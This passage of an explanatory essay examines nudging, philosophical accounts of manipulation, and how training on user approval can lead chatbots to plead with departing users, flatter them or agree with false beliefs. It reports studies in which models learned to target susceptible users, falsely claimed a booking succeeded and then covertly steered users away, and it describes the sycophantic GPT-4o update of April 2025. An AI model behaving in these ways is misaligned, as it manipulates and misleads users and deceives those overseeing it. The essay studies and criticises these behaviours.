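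Mara's chatbot could teach her to do the sleep exercises from memory, or show her how to work out what each session costs. Boosts like these take time and effort, however, and an exhausted user may prefer a good default to a lesson. They also conflict with the company's interests, because a user who has mastered the exercises has less reason to pay for them.

### How well nudges work

The ethical debate would matter less if nudges had little effect. *The effectiveness of nudging*, by Mertens and three colleagues (2022), combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average nudged person would score higher than about two thirds of people who were not nudged. The analysis also found moderate publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often. Replication Index's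 *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that most of the hundreds of studies on nudging reported a positive effect, which could be because nudges work well or because failures stay unpublished.

Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and concluded that after proper correction for this bias, "no evidence for the effectiveness of nudges remains". Their conclusion is about the average, so some nudges could still work well. The research-methods blog Data Colada goes further and argues that such averages are meaningless, which seems right for practical purposes. An average over pension defaults, cafeteria layouts and stickers on light switches can't be used to predict how many users a preselected pause would retain. To find out, the company or a regulator would have to test the company's own form.

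Researchers have also tested Bovens's suspicion that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, mostly by telling people about a default and seeing whether it still worked. In Michaelsen's review, most experiments found that disclosure made no significant difference. In one exception, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% with disclosure. In a few others, disclosure made people more likely to accept the default.

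These results are less reassuring than they look. In several studies, only about half of the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer simple questions about the disclosure they had just seen. Some people who were shown no disclosure had probably noticed the default anyway. Most of the experiments also promoted something benign, such as charity or healthy food. In a hypothetical choice of apartment features, disclosure reduced the effect of a default for luxury extras but not of one for environmentally friendly features. This is only one experiment, but it fits the idea that people resist a nudge when they realise it serves the seller. Other studies found that people who learned afterwards that they had been nudged thought worse of whoever had done it.

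Language models can now write nudges tailored to each person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* with 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Once a week for five rounds, a chatbot sent each student a report on their electricity and hot-water use. One group received it as text and another as an image. A third group received the image with an estimate of possible savings and suggestions that a language model had tailored to their habits, such as taking a slightly shorter shower.

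The third group used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day than the text group, and its saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher. The 9.8-point difference for hot water was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The image alone brought no clear improvement.

Unlike many studies of persuasion by chatbots, this one measured what the students did, using meter readings and billing records they passed on. But no group received similar suggestions without personalisation, so nobody can tell whether tailoring mattered or whether any practical tip would have worked. The suggestions were closer to advice than to a preselected option, because the students could read them and judge whether they made sense. A researcher checked every personalised suggestion before it went out, which a company with a million users could not do by hand.

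### Acceptable and manipulative messages to stroke patients

Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, offer concrete wording for the boundary between nudging and manipulation. They examine how design choices affect the legal status of a chatbot that supports stroke survivors at home. For each of six principles, they give one message that they consider an acceptable nudge and one that they consider manipulative. In shortened form, the pairs are:

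| Principle | Acceptable | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Time for hand exercises: now or later? | Start now or your recovery will fail. |
| Transparency | Your rehab plan has hand exercises today. | You should do your exercises now. |
| Truthfulness | Today's questionnaire will help track your recovery. | 90% of patients like you never skip. |
| Proportionality | Your medication supports your recovery. | Your medication rules out another stroke. |
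| Vulnerability | If you're tired, try a shorter session. | If you skip, you are failing your family. |
| Patient's goals | You set a goal of daily walks. Go now? | You should walk 10,000 steps a day. |

The pair about medication is clear because no drug can guarantee that a patient will never have another stroke, and someone who believes the promise may ignore new symptoms. The message about failing one's family is also clearly wrong because it uses guilt against people who may already feel like a burden, much as the lonely message uses Mara's guilt about leaving people.

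In Marsfeldt and colleagues' example, the claim about 90% of patients is manipulative because it is fabricated. Citing a true figure would be an ordinary appeal to a social norm, although "patients like you" could still mislead if the company chose the comparison group to suit its purpose. The threat that recovery will fail is wrong for a similar reason, since missing one session will not ruin the recovery. A therapist could properly warn that weeks without exercise will probably slow the hand's recovery.

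The supposedly acceptable half of that pair is questionable, because "Now or later?" leaves out "not today". Salespeople use the same trick when they ask whether a customer wants to pay by card or in cash. A button for skipping the session would fix this.

"You should do your exercises now" is a direction without a reason, but it is hard to see as manipulation. The patient knows who is speaking, what she is being told to do and probably why, and physiotherapists often talk this way. The demand for 10,000 steps is bad advice for many stroke survivors and does not fit what the patient asked for, but it hides nothing either. Both messages are tactless, and a designer should avoid them, but counting bluntness as manipulation makes the word less useful for the serious cases. The table's heading also links all six manipulative messages to exclusion under the European Union's AI Act, although the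 paper explains that the ban requires much more, including likely significant harm.

Reminding a patient of her own goal is acceptable only while she still has that goal. Someone who promised in hospital to walk every day may have changed her mind after a fall, and a chatbot that keeps quoting the promise would then be holding her to a goal she has given up.

Marsfeldt and colleagues add that nudges must avoid conflicts of interest, particularly over medicines and commercial products. This requirement is harder for Mara's chatbot to meet than any of the six principles. The message "You planned to do your sleep exercise tonight. Would you like to start, or skip it?" is honest, easy to refuse and based on her own plan. If the company sends it only in the week before her subscription renews, the wording is just as good, but the company has timed it to serve its own goal.

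## What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that wrongs a person by misusing her beliefs, emotions or weaknesses. Self-interest alone does not make influence manipulative, so a company does not manipulate a customer merely by timing a friendly reminder to suit its renewal date. Philosophers disagree about how to make the definition precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics that a man called Irving might try on a woman called Tonya after his reasons have failed to convince her. He might charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her or sulk. All ten could reasonably count as manipulation, but exaggeration works best if Tonya doesn't notice it, while sulking works only if she does. A good definition has to cover both without also counting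 every use of a cheerful tone as manipulation.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. For example, a system might learn when a user tends to be tired and lonely, and show her an upgrade offer then. She might think the offer over and buy the upgrade without knowing why it appeared when it did.

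This account clearly distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, which are both done openly. A robber's threat, for example, works only if the victim is aware of it.

But people also manipulate each other openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, knowing this will make her feel extremely guilty. She cancels, even though she may understand exactly what he is doing.

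A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that if Janice was able to resist, she merely acted on a bad reason, and that if she was not, her father coerced her. This reply seems too hasty, since giving someone a bad reason because it will sway her is a large part of what people mean by manipulation, and "coercion" is a strong word for what a worried father did.

Klenk also gives an argument that does not depend on the example. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride by asking her to imagine her colleagues' reactions. If manipulation has to be hidden, he stops being a manipulator once she sees through him, even though he has done the same thing. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also suggests the wrong remedy, because a government could claim to reduce manipulation by training users to spot it, without requiring companies to change anything.

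A weaker version requires only that the influencer hide his purpose. This fits Mara's case better, because she can read "I'll be so lonely without you" but may not guess that the company uses the line to keep people paying. However, a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither his method nor his purpose, and most people consider nagging manipulative.

### The influencer's own standards

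*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes manipulation as trying to move a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings, as if adjusting levers. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what is important in it.

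Iago does this to Othello by making him jealous over an affair that never happened. Noggle's everyday example is a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, so Hansel, who wants Chinese, sulks. Gretel already knows what he prefers, so his sulking tells her nothing new. He is trying to make her give his preference more weight than he thinks it should have.

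Noggle judges influencers by their own view of what the other person should believe, want and feel. He models this on lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, while someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is not lying. On this view, an advertiser who sincerely believes in his emotional advertisement does not manipulate anyone. When a colleague offered this case as a counterexample, Noggle accepted the result but replied that the advertiser might still be doing something wrong.

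A standard that depends on what the influencer thinks is generous to companies. A founder who sincerely thought that leaving her app was a betrayal could make users feel guilty about leaving without manipulating them. Barnhill and others avoid this result by using standards that do not depend on the influencer's views, but under those standards people can manipulate without knowing it. Noggle worried that his own version would be hard to apply, because outsiders rarely know what someone privately thinks another person ought to feel. Companies may be easier to check than friends, since their system prompts, test results and internal messages can record what they believed.

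Pressure is the other difficulty, because someone who gives in to nagging may have no false belief or misplaced emotion and may only want the noise to stop. In 2025 Noggle proposed that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that someone who yields to pressure mistakenly acts against their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. Noggle's account doesn't always seem right, since giving in to get a quiet evening can be a sensible decision.

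### Too little reflection

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as people imagine. A milder one is a campaign that tells people their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The claim is true, but most people would worry much less if they saw the numbers.

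The word "sufficiently" matters because without it, a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice would count as a manipulator. Someone still has to decide how much reflection is enough, and Sunstein accepts that manipulation comes in degrees. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) instead describes manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective choice. The new wording seems to put more emphasis on how the influencer treats the person than on how much thinking the person does.

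Frightening truths are a problem for any account that defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Some governments require cigarette packets to show pictures of people with life-threatening illnesses. A smoker who already knows the statistics may throw the packet away in disgust, without learning anything new or deliberating. Yet it seems odd to say that the government manipulated him. He may have known the risk for years without fearing it, in which case the picture makes his reaction fit the facts better.

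The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it is hard to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If bypassing reason means not deliberating at all, none of the ten tactics Irving uses on Tonya counts as manipulation, because she is still thinking. If it means any non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview counts. And if emotions can be part of reasoning, we still need to know which emotional appeals are manipulative, which was the original question.

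Massimo Renzo therefore argues that manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. On his view, manipulation means intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. This describes the lonely message well, because Mara may think hard about whether she is hurting someone, and the message depends on her doing so.

### Pressure or trickery

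In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. She is not convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. They place such cases between persuasion and coercion. Treating manipulation as pressure short of coercion accounts easily for nagging, sulking and Janice's father, but not for Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him.

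Several philosophers have concluded that manipulation can be either pressure or trickery. Joel Rudinow defined it similarly in 1978, as influencing someone through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This account covers most of Irving's list, but it does not explain why two such different things should share a name, and it may cover too much. Poker players use trickery when they bluff, and people apply pressure when they keep repeating sound arguments after being told to stop, but few people would call either manipulation.

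Krook (2025) notes in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the meaning of manipulation varies by field. In medicine, it can mean deceiving a patient into consenting, and in finance, getting people to trade at an artificially inflated price. He finds deception or trickery common to these uses. This account leaves out a doctor who threatens to be upset, perhaps the closest human parallel to a chatbot that says it will be lonely.

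Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, and he gives up on finding necessary and sufficient conditions. He links the cases through the image of operating a person like a machine. Exploiting a weakness, hiding the influence and departing from what people would expect in the situation all strengthen the resemblance. This is probably the most accurate description of how people use the word "manipulation", but it gives a designer little help in judging a borderline message.

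### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition has two conditions. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. Roughly, he would have chosen the method even if it did not show her those reasons. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

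One of his examples is Zaire, an online marketing expert who does not plan to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, yet she begins to doubt her decision. The advertisers hide nothing from her, but they do not care whether their pictures show her a reason to have a child.

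The definition is broad. A parent who distracts a toddler from a biscuit meets both conditions, and so may a robber, since Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. He accepts this breadth because he does not define manipulation as wrong, and he suspects that parents' manipulation of young children is often permissible. Anyone who wants to ban manipulation would therefore need a further test to identify the harmful kind.

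### Five test cases

We can compare the accounts by applying them to the same five cases. The first is the guilt trip Janice's father uses. The second is a health warning, an accurate, frightening picture on a cigarette packet. The third is flattery that a user requests, when she asks a chatbot to tell her she is brilliant before a job interview. The fourth is an accurate argument, a company's correct statement that an annual plan costs less, which it uses only because it sells. The fifth is reply D, the lonely message to Mara. The theorists have not judged most of these cases themselves, so most of the verdicts are inferences from their definitions.

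| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Influencer's own standards | Too little reflection | Pressure or trickery | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt trip | No | Only if he thinks she should feel less guilty | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Frightening, true health warning | No | No, if the sender thinks the fear fits the danger | Unclear | Probably not | Only if the sender ignores whether it shows the danger |
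| Flattery on request | No | Only if it aims to make her believe false praise | Perhaps | No | Yes, if nobody cares whether she deserves it |
| Accurate argument chosen because it sells | Usually not | No | No | No | Yes |
| "I'll be so lonely without you" | If she cannot see why she received it | Yes, if the company thinks her guilt is misplaced | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the company uses it only because it works |

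On Noggle's account, the father in Barnhill's story does not manipulate Janice, because he thinks it is right for her to feel extremely guilty. This is a good reason not to judge influence by the influencer's standards alone.

The flattery seems harmless, and Sunstein would say that the user's consent justifies it even if it is manipulative. It would be different if she had asked whether her business plan was any good, because she would take the praise as a judgement.

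Only Klenk's definition counts the accurate argument as manipulative, which seems wrong for a single message, because the user gets a true and relevant reason and can check it. But a company that chooses messages only by what sells will send a false or irrelevant one as soon as it sells better. This indifference is therefore more useful as a warning sign about a company's methods than as a test of each message.

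### Why manipulation is usually wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator can find a hidden bomb only by playing on a terrorist's emotions, most people would want him to do it. When manipulation is wrong, harm does not fully explain why. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to return, and Irving uses guilt to stop her. She benefits, but it would still have been better if he had found another way.

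The most common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that manipulation is often harmless or even valuable, as in courtship, which may require some of it. But someone can choose freely among options she has been misled about and still fail to run her life as she intends, which weakens Buss's first point.

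Renzo's explanation is that a manipulator uses a person's own ability to reason and act for the manipulator's ends. Mara keeps paying because she is considerate, a quality she values in herself, and the company profits from it. Renzo applies this explanation to well-meant manipulation too, so a company could not defend the lonely message by showing that Mara slept better because she stayed.

### Whether a chatbot can manipulate without intending to

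When a friend pleads with Mara, somebody means something by it. With a chatbot, that may not be so, which suggests the following argument:

1. Manipulation requires an intention to influence someone.
2. Chatbots have no intentions.
3. Therefore chatbots cannot manipulate anyone.

There are good reasons to think manipulation requires intention. Sunstein points out that cold weather changes people's behaviour without prompting them to deliberate, yet nobody calls the weather manipulative. Noggle thinks that only intention separates a therapist who uses conditioning to help a patient from a brainwasher who uses the same technique.

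Even if the argument is sound, it protects companies less than it seems to. If an employee writes a system prompt that tells the chatbot to plead with departing users, the company manipulates Mara through the chatbot, just as swindlers have long manipulated people through letters, which also have no intentions.

It is harder to say who manipulates a user if nobody instructed the chatbot to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. It could end up using appeals that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although its designers wanted only engagement. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation between people requires only wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets her to do it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who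 manipulates her neglectful relatives by giving them extravagant presents that make them feel guilty. Some part of Joan seems to want this, but she never consciously intends it. If Baron is right, a company can manipulate users by rewarding its chatbot for keeping them and never checking how it does so.

The premise that chatbots have no intentions is also less certain than it sounds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by the computer scientist Micah Carroll and three colleagues, analyses manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so helps it score well on its training objective. The paper proposes that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing such an incentive intentionally and covertly. This definition does not mention harm, and the words "as if" allow it to be applied without settling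 whether the system has a mind.

One can test whether a chatbot's emotional pleas are aimed at keeping users by looking at when it makes them. If it pleads only with users who are about to leave, and offers a discount when pleading fails, then treating it as though it wanted to keep them predicts its behaviour well. If it also says it is lonely when the user isn't leaving, for example while helping with a tax return, the plea is more likely to be a habit of style.

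The 2023 definition still requires covertness, so an open guilt trip does not count. A later paper, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), is more flexible. It looks for hidden aims, exploited weaknesses and tailoring to the individual but does not require all three, and it assesses separately whether the influence was wrong. It also cites a finding by Contro and colleagues that chatbots often manipulate even when their instructions seem benign, which makes unintended manipulation a practical question.

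Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which pursued a hidden goal in some conditions. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion in text did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. How manipulative a conversation looks may therefore be a poor guide to how much it changes someone's mind.

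The remaining option is to define manipulation without requiring intention. Klenk (2020), in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, argues that some newsfeed algorithms manipulate users because they do not aim to reveal to users the reasons they have. His definition weakens the intention requirement but does not quite remove it, because a manipulator must still aim at some result. For a newsfeed or a chatbot, that aim must come from the designers or from the purposeful behaviour that Carroll and colleagues describe.

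Cheong's broad definition does not require intention and does not treat AI systems as agents. This puts users' interests first, but it brings back the problem of the snow. If any subtle, unnoticed influence counts as manipulation, a chatbot manipulates a user when its mention of a beach leads her, without her noticing, to look at holidays.

The argument that chatbots cannot manipulate because they lack intentions depends on what "intention" means. If it means a conscious plan to lead someone astray, the requirement is too strict even for people, since small children often manipulate others without such a plan. If it means pursuing a goal without caring about the means, then companies can have intentions, and perhaps their chatbots can too. The argument is right about blame, though. Blaming a program achieves nothing, so the blame should fall on the people who set its goal and did not check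 how it pursued that goal.

### When an emotional appeal is legitimate

Noggle's account helps to explain why some emotional appeals are acceptable. Emotions direct attention, as when fear makes it impossible to ignore an approaching tornado. Someone who vividly describes starving children, so that his listener gives their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, is not manipulating her. The political theorist Keith Dowding adds that persuaders in a democracy should not appeal to emotions they do not share. Together these ideas suggest that an emotional appeal is legitimate if it meets three conditions:

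- The emotion fits the facts.
- The speaker does not display a false emotion.
- The emotion helps the person see what matters to her in the decision.

A frightening picture on a cigarette packet is not manipulative, because smoking is dangerous enough to justify the fear and a smoker deciding whether to light up has reason to think about the danger. A campaign warning of a tripled risk of heart disease is manipulative if the increase amounts to 2 extra deaths in 100,000, because the fear it causes is out of proportion to the risk.

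In another of Noggle's examples, the emotion fits the facts but is irrelevant to the decision being made. Jill has good reason to worry that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs so that she will be too anxious to argue.

The person's own concerns must determine what matters. Otherwise, the company could always say that loyalty ought to matter to her. Mara has said that she cares about saving money and seeing her sister, so "You told me how much you miss her" may stir a strong feeling and still be legitimate. This reminder also makes her more likely to cancel, which is one reason a company might never use it.

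### Whether "I'll miss you" is a false display

The condition about false displays is the hardest for a chatbot to meet. When Mara's sister says "I'll miss you", she gives Mara evidence of how she feels, which Mara can take into account. The same words from a chatbot look like the same kind of evidence, but they don't indicate whether it feels anything. An ordinary chatbot produces text only when it receives some, so nothing is running that could miss Mara while she is away. The company can also make the chatbot say the sentence, or stop saying it, by editing the system prompt, whatever the model may or may not feel. If Dowding's rule applies to the company, the company fails that too, because it stands to lose her 15 euros.

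One defence of the chatbot is that people often say such things without deceiving anyone. Shops write "We're sorry to see you go" at the bottom of a cancellation page, and customers don't take it to mean that anyone is sad. Actors declare their love on stage. A user who has set up a romantic role-play knows that "I'll miss you" is part of the story and might be disappointed without it.

Second, nobody has shown that language models feel nothing, so calling the sentence false may be too strong. Third, the sentence may do some good. A lonely user who hears it at the end of an evening may sleep better, and she loses nothing by it.

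The comparison with theatre is the best of these points, but it works only while the chatbot's words stay inside the story. If an actor stepped off the stage and asked a woman in the audience to renew her season ticket because he would miss her, he would no longer be acting. Knowing that a program wrote the words does not fully protect a user either. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy to talk to it.

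Uncertainty about whether models have feelings is a weak defense for the company. If it has no evidence of a feeling, it should not report one to a customer who is making a decision, just as it should not claim that its exercises cure insomnia just because nobody has disproved it. The sentence does give comfort, which is a reason to allow it at bedtime but not on the cancellation page.

So "I'll miss you" can be acceptable as part of a fiction the user chose, or as an obvious courtesy, but it is a false display when the chatbot offers it as a reason to stay. The company could instead say something true about Mara's feelings: "You've talked here most evenings since March, so the first week without it may feel strange." That might make her hesitate just as much, but she can judge whether it is true and whether it matters.

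### Where the accounts agree

The accounts disagree about what is necessary for manipulation, but between them they identify features that are jointly enough. A message is manipulative on all of them if:

1. the person cannot easily see what the message is for or why she received it;
2. it puts pressure on a weakness of hers, such as guilt or loneliness;
3. it produces a belief or feeling that the sender knows the facts do not support;
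4. it works by keeping her from properly considering her own reasons;
5. the sender would use it whether or not it gave her a good reason.

Reply D has all five features if the company knows the chatbot isn't lonely, chooses the line because of Mara's notes about guilt, and keeps it because fewer people cancel. If the model produces the same sentence once by accident, and Mara laughs and clicks "Cancel", the reply may have none of them.

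## How training and revenue reward emotional influence

A chatbot that tells a user "I'll be so lonely without you" once, by accident, does little harm. But companies train their models to give replies people like, and this can make such messages common without anyone at the company asking for them.

### Training on human approval

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe three phases:

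1. Developers train the model on examples of good replies.
2. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers build a second program, the reward model, which scores any reply by how much people would probably like it.
3. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

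The reward model predicts which replies people will pick, but not their reasons. If people slightly prefer replies that sound devoted or hurt, those replies score higher, whether or not they help anyone.

In the third phase, a chatbot that pursued the score alone might end up giving everyone the same few high-scoring replies, or drift towards odd text that the reward model misjudges. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to maximise:

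**average reward − β × divergence from the starting model**

The divergence (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if every reply keeps its original probability, and it grows as the probabilities change. The number β sets how much each unit of change costs. This problem has an exact solution, in which each reply gets the following probability:

**original probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z**

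Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### A worked example

Suppose the starting model has only two ways to answer Mara when she wants to cancel. It pleads with her 5% of the time and gives a neutral confirmation 95% of the time. The reward model scores the plea at 0.8 and the confirmation at 0.5, and β is 0.1. Before dividing by Z, the two replies have these weights:

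- plea: 0.05 × exp(8) ≈ 149
- confirmation: 0.95 × exp(5) ≈ 141

The plea's share is 149 out of 290, or about 51%. One user in twenty used to get it, and now every second user does. The penalty keeps the share from rising further:

| Share of pleas | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (start) | 0.515 | 0 | 0.515 |
| 51% | 0.654 | 0.087 | 0.567 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.500 |

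A slight preference is enough to cause this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common formula for turning people's choices into rewards, a gap of 0.3 means that people pick the plea over the confirmation about 57% of the time. The result also depends heavily on β. Doubling β to 0.2 would keep the plea's share at 19%, while halving it to 0.05 would push the share above 95%.

The result also depends on how often the starting model makes the plea. A plea that began at 0.1% would reach only 2%, and one that the starting model never produced would stay at zero. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it, and this changed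 the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

They also show that a company can get a similar effect without further training by having the model write several replies and sending the one with the highest score. In Mara's case, 14 drafts would be enough, because the chance that at least one is a plea is about 51%, and a plea always scores highest.

Real training is more complicated than this example. A chatbot chooses among a vast number of possible replies, and training only approximates the exact solution. Developers usually combine several rewards, and a reward for honesty could cancel the plea's advantage. Averages can mislead, because a few pleas with extremely high scores can make pleading more common even if most pleas score badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the name now covers several overlapping methods, some of which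 don't use a separate reward model. The method Rafailov and colleagues propose skips the reward model but aims at the same solution, so the problem remains.

The example also scores one reply at a time, so it wouldn't count any regret Mara felt three months later about staying, and it assumes that every user likes the plea equally. In practice some would like it and others would hate it, so a model that could tell them apart would score higher by pleading only with those who like it.

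### Models that learned to target susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this kind of targeting with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained open model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one scenario, people told a therapy chatbot that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else properly.

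In another scenario, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that it had booked their trip. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began steering people away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Adding safety examples to the therapy training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

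No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such ratings, but not how many people would give them. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users sometimes approved of risky conversations. People do sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them, but neither finding shows that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out its most susceptible users.

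Paid raters offer some protection against emotional influence, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. A chatbot with saved notes on Mara has much more information it could use to influence her.

### What happens when developers make a model warmer

Training a chatbot to sound friendlier may also make it agree with users more than the company intended. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

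The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user added a mistaken belief, and 11.9 points when she said she was sad. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models reject the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

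Retraining alone did not cause the drop in accuracy. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also tended to reduce accuracy, but less consistently. Except for one small model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the drop.

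These models learned to please people from examples, without being rewarded for it, perhaps because people who are comforting someone in writing seldom contradict them. This is worrying for products like Mara's, which are supposed to sound warm and which people often use when they feel low. The size of the effect in such products is uncertain, though, because companies may train their models more carefully and the questions all had known answers, unlike most questions people ask when they want personal advice.

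### Why people prefer the chatbot that takes their side

When a user describes a quarrel with a friend, there may be no correct answer, and sycophancy then means taking the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

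According to a preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the tests ran from March to August 2025 on models including OpenAI's GPT-5. Companies have released several generations of models since, so the 49% figure is not an estimate for the chatbots of late 2026.

The researchers then had 800 people in the United States discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o whose system prompt told it to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those who talked to the flattering version, which treated their behaviour as justified, rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two experiments with invented conflicts, that willingness was 28% and 21% lower. Yet people rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the chatbot more, and in the live chats they were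 13% more inclined to use it again.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Some participants may also have been right about their own quarrels, so being less willing to apologise was not always a mistake. But participants clearly preferred flattery, and that preference matters most for training. If people give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side, a company that trains on those ratings will get a chatbot that does so more often.

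In one of the experiments with invented conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. Warm, human-like replies affected people's judgements of the conflict no more than machine-like replies with the same message. Together with the Oxford results, this suggests that a friendly tone is a problem mainly when agreement comes with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this problem in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

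Before the launch, the new version did well on the usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

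OpenAI's explanation is the best public evidence that training on users' ratings can make a real product worse, but it is the company's own account. OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky.

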